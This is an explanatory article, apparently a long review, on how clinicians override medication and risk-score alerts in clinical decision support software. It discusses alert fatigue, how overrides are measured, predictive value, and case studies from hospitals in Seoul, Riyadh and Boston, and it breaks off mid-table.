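# Clinician overrides of clinical decision support and alert fatigue

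## How decision-support alerts work and what counts as an override

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the point of a decision. The most familiar example is the medication alert, which warns a doctor ordering a drug that the dose looks high, that the patient has an allergy on file, or that the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. Hospitals run these checks to prevent adverse drug events (ADEs), the injuries that medications cause.

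*Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance* (Bittmann, Haefeli and Seidling, 2022) reports that clinicians override 49 to 100% of medication alerts in routine practice. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians pay less attention to alerts, including important ones. Researchers attribute it to too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones. But an override can also be the right decision, because the warning may not fit the patient or the doctor may have weighed the risk before placing the order. A 90% override rate is therefore not enough to show whether staff are careless or the alert is bad.

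### One prescription, from order to alert

*Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps for ordering a drug at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Suppose a doctor in the emergency department wants to give levofloxacin, an antibiotic that leaves the body mainly through the kidneys. In the order entry system, the software clinicians use to order drugs and tests, she selects the patient, confirms the diagnosis, searches for the drug and enters the dose, route and duration. Before she confirms the order, the software compares it with the patient's current drugs, allergies, age and laboratory results. If a rule matches, such as one that calls for a smaller dose of levofloxacin when kidney function is poor, the alert "fires", meaning that a message appears.

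The rule behind an alert comes from a knowledge base, a database of drug facts and warning conditions. Some hospitals write their own rules, many buy them from a commercial vendor, and some do both.

In other hospitals, the order system sends the order to separate software for checking. *CDS Hooks* is a standard for this exchange from HL7, an organization that writes rules for sharing health data. One part of the standard, *Order Sign*, specifies that the check happens when the clinician is ready to sign a draft order that already includes the dose, quantity and route. The order system sends the draft with patient data, and the decision-support service should reply in about half a second with "cards", short messages that the order system may display. The service receives only the data it has requested and is allowed to read, so a rule that is correct about the drug can still be wrong for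 the patient because the service lacks a laboratory value or a line in the notes.

### The main types of medication alert

| Alert type | What the software compares with the order | What resolves the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-drug interaction (DDI): two drugs change each other's effect or toxicity | The patient's other drugs | Dropping or replacing one of the two |
| Allergy | Allergies on file | A different drug |
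| Dose | The usual limits for that drug | A different dose |
| Duplicate | Other orders for the same or a similar drug | Dropping one order |
| Kidney function | Laboratory results such as creatinine, which rises as the kidneys fail | A smaller dose or a different drug |
| Age | The patient's age | Usually a different drug |
| Formulary | The hospital's list of preferred drugs | A substitute from the list |

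Real systems have other types of alerts too. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, covers alerts about pregnancy and about diseases that make a drug unsafe.

The last column of the table matters because some alerts are easier to comply with than others. Jung and colleagues separate adjustable alerts, which the doctor can satisfy by editing the order, from non-adjustable ones, which the doctor can satisfy only by choosing another drug. Dose alerts are adjustable, while interaction, duplicate and age alerts are not. Kidney alerts can be either, depending on the message. A doctor can comply with a dose alert in a few keystrokes, but complying with an interaction alert can mean choosing the treatment again.

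Prescribers see most of these alerts first, because the check runs when they order the drug. Pharmacists may see the same interaction, allergy, dose and kidney warnings again when they process the order, and may also handle formulary substitutions. Nurses may see interaction, allergy or dose warnings when they give the drug. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), notes that physician assistants, pharmacists and nursing staff now use these systems alongside doctors. But coverage varies. In the Seoul emergency department, nurses gave the final confirmation for as-needed drugs but received no medication alerts.

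How staff respond to an alert also depends on their job. In one study that Bittmann and colleagues collected, staff accepted 25.5% of interaction alerts when prescribing and 54.4% when giving the drug. An acceptance rate is hard to interpret without knowing the job of the person who saw the alert.

### Why the databases warn about so much

AHRQ recounts that researchers at a few leading hospitals built the first decision-support systems in the 1990s and 2000s for their own patients and adjusted them as they went. Under a 2009 US law, the government then paid hospitals and doctors to adopt certified electronic records. The second stage of the programme required them to keep drug-interaction and drug-allergy checks switched on for the whole reporting period. The share of non-federal acute care hospitals with a certified record rose from 59% in 2013 to 97% in 2014. Hospitals needed decision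 support that would work at any site, so most of what clinicians use today comes from vendors and fits local practice less closely than the early systems did.

A vendor that sells one database to many hospitals has good reason to make it complete, because a missing interaction is an obvious defect in the product, while an unnecessary one burdens the clinician who has to read it. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* found that Multum, a commercial database, held 91% of a reference set of high-severity interactions, significantly more than either of the two public sources in the title. But complete databases also produce many warnings that rarely matter. *Comparison of potential drug-drug interactions with metabolic syndrome medications* found that Drugs.com listed about one and a half times as many potential interactions as Micromedex, a more selective database.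 Some of the listed pairs were routine treatment, such as pioglitazone with metformin, two diabetes drugs that doctors combine on purpose.

The databases also differ in which interactions they list. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* checked the same patients' drugs against three databases and found 1,684 different interacting pairs, only 318 of which appeared in all three. Severity ratings differed even more. Stockley's listed the fewest pairs, 706, and rated 264 of them severe, while MediQ listed 1,161 and rated 10 severe. A hospital that showed only severe interactions would therefore get very different alerts depending on which of these two databases it used.

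In May 2019, Samsung Medical Center replaced one commercial knowledge base, Medi-Span, with a cheaper Korean one, KIMS POC, and kept the same style of on-screen message. The new database covered fewer drugs and had no duplicate or disease alerts, yet Jung and colleagues found that alerts rose from 12.6 to 14.1 per 100 orders. Rates for some individual drugs changed far more. Ketorolac, a painkiller, triggered an alert on 62.2% of orders before the switch and 8.3% after it. The rate rose from 0.1% to 57.5% for an injection of sodium bicarbonate, and from 13.8% to 31.5% for levofloxacin 750 mg. The database may not explain all of these changes, because this was a before-and-after comparison and prescribing also shifted (ketorolac orders fell by more than 40%). But a change in the drug's actual risk is unlikely to explain the increase for sodium bicarbonate.

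### Alerts from a risk score

Alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and for general deterioration often use an early warning score, a number calculated from vital signs and records to estimate the risk of sepsis, intensive care transfer or death. The software can recompute the score whenever new values arrive, even if nobody is placing an order. If the score is a predicted probability, the hospital picks a threshold, and the alert fires when a patient's probability crosses it.

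The risk threshold for a deterioration alert directly determines how many alerts fire. If a hospital raises it from 5% to 20%, patients whose risk lies between those figures no longer trigger alerts, including the few who will deteriorate. Lowering it again restores the alerts for those patients, along with the false alarms. A drug-interaction rule has no such threshold, because a patient either takes both drugs or does not. A hospital can only turn these rules off, rewrite them, or hide those below a chosen severity level.

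The two kinds of alert also require different responses. A medication alert concerns a draft order, so anyone can look up afterwards whether the order changed. A risk score is mostly a prompt to examine the patient. If a doctor does so, finds nothing wrong and closes the alert, the log may show only a dismissal, even though the doctor responded fully.

### Interruptive and passive alerts, soft and hard stops

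An interruptive alert stops the clinician's work until she responds, usually through a pop-up window that requires a click or a reason. A passive alert appears without interrupting work. The same advice can take either form. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) built two versions of a recommendation to prescribe a standard drug for inpatients with heart failure, one as an interruptive alert at order entry and the other as a line in the sidebar of the record. The Seoul system is passive because its warning is text within the order screen, and the doctor can confirm the order without touching it.

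Interruptive alerts differ in how hard they are to override. A clinician can dismiss a soft stop herself, sometimes after giving a reason. A hard stop blocks the order unless she changes it or someone else releases it. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) define hard stops similarly in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, as alerts that either prevent an action altogether or allow it only if a third party overrides the alert.

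Other papers define hard and soft stops differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* defines a hard stop as any alert that the prescriber must respond to before moving on, and a soft stop as one she can close without making a decision. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a soft stop may require a reason, and an alert that needs only acknowledgement is called passive. A pop-up that requires a reason before letting the order through would be a hard stop in the first paper and a soft stop in the second. A reader comparing two "hard stop" results therefore has to check whether the clinician could get past each alert on her own.

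### What counts as an override

Bittmann and colleagues count a medication alert as accepted when the clinician changes or cancels the order so that the alert no longer applies, and as overridden when the clinician continues with the order unchanged. Some responses fit neither definition, such as when a doctor halves a dose but it is still above the limit.

Researchers who identify overrides from logs need a rule for each type of alert. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* counts an interaction alert as overridden if the physician ordered both drugs, and a dose alert as overridden if the physician didn't change the dose-related parts of the order, such as the daily dose or the number of days. Under such a rule, any edit to those fields can be counted as acceptance, even if the physician made it for a reason unrelated to the alert.

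Orders that are deleted and then re-entered are a bigger problem. When a doctor deletes a drug order after an alert, the log shows an alert with no order, which Jung and colleagues count as not overridden. But the doctor may enter the same order again later. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) looked for this in the same emergency department in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*. They reviewed the charts behind 382 alerts and counted an override if the patient received the identical prescription within 48 hours. Their override rate was 92.9%, compared with 61.9% in their earlier log-based study.

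Park and colleagues acknowledge that part of that gap has other causes, since the hospital had changed its database and they had deliberately picked alerts that doctors often override. Comparing the two methods on the same 382 alerts is cleaner. The count of overrides was 200 (52%) in the logs and 355 (93%) after chart review, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances were reclassified as overrides. The 48-hour window may count too many overrides, since a patient's condition can change in two days and a doctor may reorder a drug for a new reason. Still, a log that ignores re-entered orders can badly overstate how often an alert changed treatment.

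Whether a clinician overrides or accepts an alert doesn't always show whether she follows its advice, because she may order or cancel treatment later. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians who overrode it had to choose a justification, such as "will order different dose" or "will discuss with patient". Those who chose the first may have been about to follow most of the advice. Clicking "accept" only moved the suggested orders into a basket, where clinicians could still leave them pending or cancel them.

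Definitions of an override also differ for alerts that don't require a response. In Seoul, a doctor who confirms an order beneath a line of warning text is counted as overriding the alert, even if she never noticed the text. Under the HL7 standard, the order system can report a card as accepted or overridden, but it reports nothing if the clinician doesn't interact with the card, partly because she may still act on it later. The same behaviour would therefore raise the override rate in Seoul but go unreported under HL7. Pharmaceutical Press' *What is alert fatigue in healthcare?* (2026), an explainer from a publisher of drug-information products, uses a third definition, in which dismissing an alert is an override, without mentioning what happened to the order.

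These counts don't measure whether the clinician was right. Researchers call an override appropriate if independent reviewers, using set criteria and the patient's chart, judge it clinically justified. Park and colleagues judged separately whether each alert suited the patient and whether the doctor's response did, because the right response to an unsuitable alert may be to override it rather than follow it. The counting rule also affects which cases are reviewed. If a study samples only the overrides in the log, reviewers never see an order that a doctor withdrew and re-entered an hour later.

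## Why frequent false alerts weaken attention

Most orders are safe, so even a fairly accurate warning rule fires mostly on orders that need no change. Clinicians who see mostly false alerts have good reason to dismiss them, but they may then dismiss the true ones too.

### How an accurate rule produces mostly false alerts

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. It depends on prevalence, the share of orders that are dangerous; sensitivity, the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert; and the false-positive rate, the share of safe orders that trigger one.

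PPV = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + ((1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)]

Suppose clinicians enter 10,000 orders, of which 50 are dangerous. A rule with 90% sensitivity flags 45 of the 50. If its false-positive rate is 10%, it also flags 995 of the 9,950 safe orders. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 45 out of 1,040, or 4.3%, so someone who checks every alert reviews about 23 for each dangerous order they find.

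If clinicians override all 995 false alerts and wrongly override 9 of the 45 true ones, their override rate is 96.5%. Reviewers who read the charts would find 99.1% of those overrides justified. Yet the clinicians would miss a fifth of the dangers the software flagged, along with the five it never flagged.

The table compares this rule with a more selective one that has a 2% false-positive rate, assuming clinicians make the same nine mistakes under both.

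| | 10% false-positive rate | 2% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 45 | 45 |
| False alerts | 995 | 199 |
| PPV | 4.3% | 18.4% |
| Override rate | 96.5% | 85.2% |
| Share of overrides that are justified | 99.1% | 95.7% |
| Flagged dangers that still pass | 9 of 45 | 9 of 45 |

The false-positive rate matters so much because safe orders outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1. Raising the first rule's sensitivity to 100% would increase its positive predictive value to only 4.8%. The share of justified overrides is lower under the better rule because there are fewer false alerts to override, so a hospital's overrides may look worse on review after it improves its alerts.

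### The trade-off between misses and false alarms

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in almost all safety-related workplaces, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss few critical events, and most of the alarms are therefore false. Drug database vendors take much the same approach.

Raising the threshold of a bed-exit alarm reduced false alarms but made it miss more bed-exit readings. In *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions*, a model used data from wearable motion sensors to recognise when someone was leaving a bed. With the alarm threshold at 0.20, it caught 94.1% of the bed-exit readings and gave 4.0 false alarms an hour. At 0.70, it caught 87.0% and gave 0.7 false alarms an hour.

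Signal detection theory treats a person's or machine's ability to tell signals from noise as separate from the threshold for reporting a signal. Only improving that ability, for instance by adding a laboratory result to a drug rule, can reduce both misses and false alarms.

The same distinction applies to the clinician, who is a second detector. She may override more alerts because she wants stronger evidence before changing an order, even though she can still tell good warnings from bad, or she may have stopped reading the alerts, in which case she can't tell them apart at all. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know how many true alerts she accepts and how many false ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* made this kind of comparison for people searching for rare targets. Participants who did well when targets were common also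 gave fewer false alarms when targets were rare, which suggests better discrimination rather than a greater readiness to say "yes". An override log doesn't allow this comparison because it doesn't record which alerts were true.

### Three explanations for ignored alerts

Desensitization means that repeated exposure itself weakens the response. In the "cry wolf" version, people who get many false alarms lose trust in the system and respond more slowly or less often. They may match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, acting on about one alert in 23 if one in 23 is true. Psychologists call this probability matching. With desensitization, a new alert should get a strong response at first and a weaker one later. If lost trust is the cause, the decline should be steeper where more of the alerts are false.

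Overload means that a clinician has too much to process in the time available. If overload weakens attention, then attention should depend on how many patients the clinician has, how sick they are and how many alerts arrive together. It should not depend on how long an alert has been in use, and it should recover on a quiet day.

Rational dismissal means giving an alert as much attention as it is worth. If checking an alert takes a minute, finding a dangerous order takes 23 minutes under the first rule in the table and about five and a half under the second. A clinician might sensibly skip a warning she has already considered and still check any that could mean serious harm. If clinicians behave this way, overrides should be concentrated among repeated and low-risk alerts, and responses to important ones should not decline. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts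 and Clinical Decision Support* applies a similar idea to design, proposing that an alert's sensitivity and interruptiveness should be proportional to how critical the problem is.

Evidence on the cry-wolf effect from outside order entry is mixed. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a scoping review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies of alerting, and some of the studies linked frequent, low-specificity alerts to reduced responsiveness. But in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants watching road scenes ignored warning cues whether the cues were reliable or not. The same paper cites driving-simulator studies in which compliance was about the same at different false-alarm rates.

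### Workload, repeated alerts and past exposure

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations for alert fatigue, desensitization and overload, using three and a half years of records from community health centers in and around New York City. The 112 primary care clinicians in the study received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,000 drug-interaction and allergy alerts. The researchers calculated how often each clinician accepted alerts and examined which factors predicted acceptance.

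Clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders when they received more per visit and when more of them were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already seen the reminder for the same patient that year. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, and each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats with a 10% lower one. The pattern was weaker for drug alerts, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those, so the rate had little room to fall. Clinicians with more patients or more visits a year accepted alerts about as often as their colleagues.

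Ancker and colleagues see these results as consistent with overload from complex work and uninformative alerts. The findings on repeats fit at least as well with clinicians rationally dismissing alerts. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time, compared with 58.4% when they had first accepted it. A doctor who has already decided that two drugs are safe together for a patient learns nothing from a second warning. Clinicians who dismiss more alerts may also receive more repeats as a result, because a dismissed vaccine reminder can come back at the next visit.

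Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which conflicts with a simple overload explanation. The acceptance rate was 1.91 times as high for each additional drug alert. Ancker and colleagues suspect that some unmeasured factor, such as patients taking many drugs, explains this result. Their workload measures were also crude, since a yearly count of visits doesn't capture how rushed a clinician was on a given afternoon.

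A smaller study, *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, did find an association with perceived workload. Thirty participants responded to alarms from patient monitors, and those who reported a higher workload answered fewer (a correlation of −0.54). But half of the participants worked with thresholds adjusted to the patient and so received fewer alarms. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of being busy from the effect of hearing more alarms.

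To test desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked how clinicians responded to six new reminders. Response peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. This is weak evidence against desensitization because six reminders is a small sample. The typical clinician also already received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so clinicians may have been desensitized before the new ones appeared.

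Measuring a physician's total exposure to alerts gives a different result. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022), in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, studied one passive alert at UCLA Health, which appeared when a patient's questionnaire suggested at least mild depression. It fired at 55,649 visits with 418 physicians. The researchers counted how many reminders of any kind, excluding medication alerts, each physician had seen in the previous 90 days. After adjustment for physician and patient characteristics, the response rate was:

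- 39% for physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts
- 42% for those who had seen 125 to 333
- 32% for those who had seen 334 to 720
- 20% for those who had seen more than 720

The number of other alerts in the same visit made less difference. The response rate was 35% with no other alerts and 30% with three or more.

The timing also suggests that accumulated exposure to alerts made physicians less responsive. Physicians responded to 50 to 60% of the depression alerts each month from September 2017 to January 2019. In June 2019 the average number of other alerts per visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and the response rate then fell gradually over many months. The decline began before a major software upgrade that November and before the pandemic.

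A gradual decline fits desensitization better than overload within a single visit. It is also hard to explain as rational dismissal of poor alerts, because the alert was useful. But physicians who see more patients also see more alerts, and Murad and colleagues did not adjust for the number of visits. They also counted any click within the alert as a response. A physician could treat the depression without clicking, so the fall in responses may overstate any fall in care.

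Physicians can also become less responsive to a single alert when it is repeated. In *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012), 178 physicians received alerts about patients who might join a clinical trial. The response rate started at about 50% and fell by 2.7% every two weeks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*. After 36 weeks, the rate was still between 30 and 40%. Referrals to the trial fell further, from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. Fatigue could explain both declines, but the physicians may also have run out of suitable patients they hadn't already asked.

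### How many seconds an alert stays open

Dwell time is the number of seconds between an alert's appearance and its dismissal. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced it as a way to evaluate interruptive prescribing alerts. *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* (Baysari, Zheng and colleagues) summarizes the results from more than 100,000 alerts at a US children's hospital. The median dwell time was 8 seconds, and staff dealt with frequent alerts faster than with alerts they saw only once (7 seconds versus 11).

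In *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019) timed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University Health System. They excluded drug-interaction and duplicate alerts, which they could not time accurately. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. Patient safety alerts stayed open for a median of 5.2 seconds, twice as long as the rest. Clinicians may have taken these more seriously, but safety alerts were also rarer and more likely to require typing or a change to the order.

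Elias and colleagues also tracked dwell time after Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure. The median was 10 seconds in the first two months, fell to 6 in the third and stayed there. Desensitization would shorten dwell time, but so would ordinary learning, because a doctor who recognises a message doesn't need to read it again.

Reading time is unlikely to overload most clinicians. The median clinician at Duke saw 12 of these alerts a month and spent less than a minute on them, although the busiest 5% averaged 169 alerts and about 13 minutes. Elias and colleagues suggest that the interruption itself may be the larger burden. Doctors can look longer at passive alerts, which they open when they choose. In *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, such alerts stayed open for a median of 15 seconds even when the doctor did not go straight to the patient's chart.

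Baysari and colleagues tested the effect of alert frequency. They trained 127 university students to order drugs in a commercial system and had each enter 60 orders. Alerts appeared on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the group, and the researchers also varied how many of the alerts were relevant. Everyone then entered the same 20 orders with the same 10 alerts. Students from the 10% group spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups.

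The extra seconds did not improve their decisions. The low-alert group answered 86.7% of the alerts correctly, against 91.1% and 86.2% for the other groups. The relevance of the earlier alerts made no difference to dwell time or accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with the cry-wolf explanation. Baysari and colleagues point out that the students never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not tell how reliable the alerts were. Hospital doctors rarely get such feedback either. But these were students working under time pressure on fictional patients, and their limited clinical knowledge may have made it hard to judge relevance.

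A short dwell time may mean that the doctor didn't read the alert, or that an experienced doctor needed only a glance. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* recommends further studies with devices such as eye trackers, which could show whether doctors looked at the text.

### Why an override rate cannot show fatigue

In the worked example with a PPV of 4.3%, a clinician who judges every alert correctly overrides only the 995 false ones, for an override rate of 95.7%. A clinician who dismisses every alert unread has a rate of 100%, which is higher by only 4.3 percentage points, the same as the PPV. A third clinician, who matches her acceptance rate to the PPV by accepting 45 alerts at random, also has an override rate of 95.7%, but she catches only about 2 of the 45 flagged dangers.

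Much of the variation in published override rates could therefore come from differences in PPV rather than in attention. A flat override rate doesn't rule out fatigue either. Ancker and colleagues note that *Drug Interaction Alert Override Rates in the Meaningful Use Era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) found no correlation between alert volume and override rate. But when clinicians override nearly all alerts, the rate can hardly rise even if their attention gets worse.

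Researchers have rarely defined alert fatigue precisely enough to detect it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only one gave a criterion for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews covered override rates, but only three covered whether the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians' own reports don't settle whether fatigue is present either. One participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from ineffective alerts because staff didn't rely on them.

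Ray and colleagues argue that wrongly blaming overrides on alert fatigue can lead to the wrong remedy. They discuss an outpatient study in which interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. If clinicians were dismissing every alert, override rates should be similar for all alert types. The clinicians may instead have misjudged interaction alerts in particular, or the alerts may have been badly designed. Making the severity of an interaction clearer might then help more than showing fewer alerts, which could let dangerous combinations through without a warning.

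Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. They describe the measure as hypothetical, and nobody has validated it. It also needs a baseline from before the fatigue set in, which a hospital that has used alerts for a decade may not have.

Measuring appropriate responses across all alerts can also hide a decline in responses to true ones. Suppose that clinicians in the worked example act on 36 of the 45 true alerts at baseline and 27 a year later, while still overriding every false one. The share of true alerts handled appropriately falls from 80% to 60%, but the share of all alerts handled appropriately falls only from 99.1% to 98.3%. To detect the decline, a hospital would have to track true alerts separately, and because only 45 of the 1,040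 alerts are true, reviewers would have to read many charts to find them.

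## What alert logs show about override rates

Order entry systems record each alert they display, the time, the clinician who saw it and how the clinician responded. To calculate an override rate, researchers export these records for a period of days or years and choose which alerts to include. They then define what counts as an override and divide the number of overrides by the number of alerts displayed. The method is cheap, needs no cooperation from clinicians and can cover millions of alerts.

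Alert logs seem to record clicks accurately. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026) compared data from Epic, a widely used commercial record system, with patients' charts at a Canadian hospital. The researchers matched 57 of 65 alerts (88%). For all 57, the data were right about who saw the alert, whether that person overrode it and when, to the minute. The sample was small, and the eight unmatched alerts suggest that the number of alerts in a log is less reliable than the details of each one.

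Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) found a similar override rate when they observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital. The prescribers overrode 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

### Pooled estimates for drug interactions

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) gives the most recent pooled estimate, an override rate of 79.8% for drug-drug interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0 to 86.7%). The review includes 44 studies, 25 of which reported acceptance or override rates. Override rates in single studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7%. The review is a preprint from November 2025, and no peer-reviewed version appears to have come out.

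An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), pooled 16 articles and found an override rate of 90% (85 to 95%). The newer figure is about ten points lower, but the two reviews pooled different sets of studies, so the difference doesn't show that clinicians have begun to accept more alerts. The 2024 analysis also reported an I² of 100%, an estimate that almost all the variation between its studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Its confidence interval describes the uncertainty in the average, not the rate a hospital should expect from its own staff.

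*Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues, reports override rates from 55 to 98% across 34 studies, without pooling them. Among the studies that reported a count, the smallest had 85 alerts from one US site and the largest had 3.1 million from ten sites. Fifteen of the 34 studies included sites in Massachusetts, so much of what is known about overrides comes from a few hospital systems with active research groups.

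Two of those Massachusetts studies, published in 2013 and 2015, each report 24,849 alerts collected over 36 months at two outpatient sites. They appear to have used the same data, yet one reported that clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts and the other 55%. If they did use the same data, the difference of five percentage points came from the researchers' choices about what to count. Villa Zapata and colleagues name inconsistent definitions as one likely cause of the wide range of results. They also point out that the studies did not report which drug database generated the alerts.

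### Variation by setting and alert type

Override rates vary widely in both hospital wards and clinics, so a study's setting is a poor predictor of its rate. In the same collection, inpatient rates ranged from 64 to 98% and outpatient rates from 55 to 95%.

Override rates vary by type of alert. The trade outlet HealthExec, in *Study: Providers override half of CDS alerts*, reports on a US study led by Karen Nanji in which clinicians overrode 53% of the alerts they received (82,889 of 157,483) on about two million medication orders. The rate was 85% for formulary alerts, 79% for age alerts and 78% for kidney alerts. A hospital's overall rate therefore depends partly on which alerts it has switched on.

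Clinicians override even alerts labeled as high severity. According to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts between 2019 and 2021. Almost half of these alerts were for one combination, a newer oral anticoagulant with a low-molecular-weight heparin, both of which prevent blood clots. The researchers traced false alerts partly to a time window that was too wide, which can make the software warn about two drugs when a doctor is only switching the patient from one to the other.

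Clinicians override some alerts much less often. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings for patients with gene variants that slow the breakdown of certain common painkillers. Between 2020 and 2024, clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). The rate was 4% in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who had received one of these painkillers before and about 4% of the rest. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug before could have it again, but the figures don't show whether anyone checked how the patient had tolerated it.

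### More than three alerts per order in Riyadh

King Saud University Medical City, which has two hospitals in Riyadh, may have the highest volume of alerts in this literature. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, analysed its logs from June 2015 to December 2017. Doctors ordered 5.1 million medications, received 4.4 million alerts, all of them soft stops, and overrode 95.2% of the alerts.

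| Alert type | Alerts displayed | Share of all alerts | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 3,549,736 | 79.8% | 94.7% |
| Dose range | 491,830 | 11.1% | 97.8% |
| Drug interaction | 318,809 | 7.2% | 97.3% |
| Missing height or weight | 47,927 | 1.1% | 89.9% |
| Drug allergy | 12,187 | 0.3% | 91.3% |
| New drug allergy | 1,455 | 0.03% | 49.3% |

Inpatient orders produced 323 alerts per 100 medications, compared with 38 for outpatient orders. Much of this came from how the software counted duplicates. To order 9 mg of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, a doctor had to select several tablet strengths that added up to 9 mg, which could set off several duplicate alerts. The system also compared new orders with drugs the patient no longer took. One sensible prescription could therefore add several overrides to the log.

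Doctors overrode 96.9% of the alerts that weren't duplicates, so duplicates don't explain the high override rate. The rate also wasn't higher where there were more alerts per order. Inpatient prescribers overrode 93.6% of their alerts and outpatient prescribers 97.8%, even though there were many more inpatient alerts. Inpatient and outpatient prescribing differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence that alert volume doesn't affect the override rate.

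Doctors overrode nearly all of the dose-range alerts, even though clinical pharmacists had adapted the rules to the hospitals' own practice.

### A change of software at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Comparisons between hospitals mix the effects of software, patients and staff. When one hospital replaces its software, its patients and staff stay much the same, so the change is a natural experiment. On 31 May 2015, Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston moved from a record system it had built itself to Epic. Its pharmacists and physicians had spent two decades choosing which drug interactions the old system warned about. The new system used a commercial database from First Databank with few changes.

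Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared outpatient logs from the last six months of the old system with those from the first six months of the new one. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders, and medication alerts of all types rose from about 9 to about 36. Clinicians accepted 30.7% of interruptive interaction alerts in the old system and 6.2% in the new one, so the override rate rose from 69.3% to 93.8%.

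Multiplying the alert rate by the acceptance rate shows that accepted alerts hardly changed, from about 0.6 per 100 orders before the switch to 0.7 after it. Overrides rose from about 1.4 to 10.3 per 100 orders. The acceptance rate may have fallen because clinicians dismissed many additional, less important warnings, not because they paid much less attention.

To test that explanation, Wright and colleagues looked at drug pairs that triggered alerts in both systems. The table lists the three most common medium-severity pairs, whose alerts clinicians could override both before and after the switch.

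| Drug pair | Accepted in the old system | Accepted in the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Citalopram and omeprazole | 212 of 716 (29.6%) | 158 of 1,773 (8.9%) |
| Amlodipine and simvastatin | 125 of 608 (20.6%) | 139 of 2,391 (5.8%) |
| Ciprofloxacin and warfarin | 133 of 419 (31.7%) | 61 of 341 (17.9%) |

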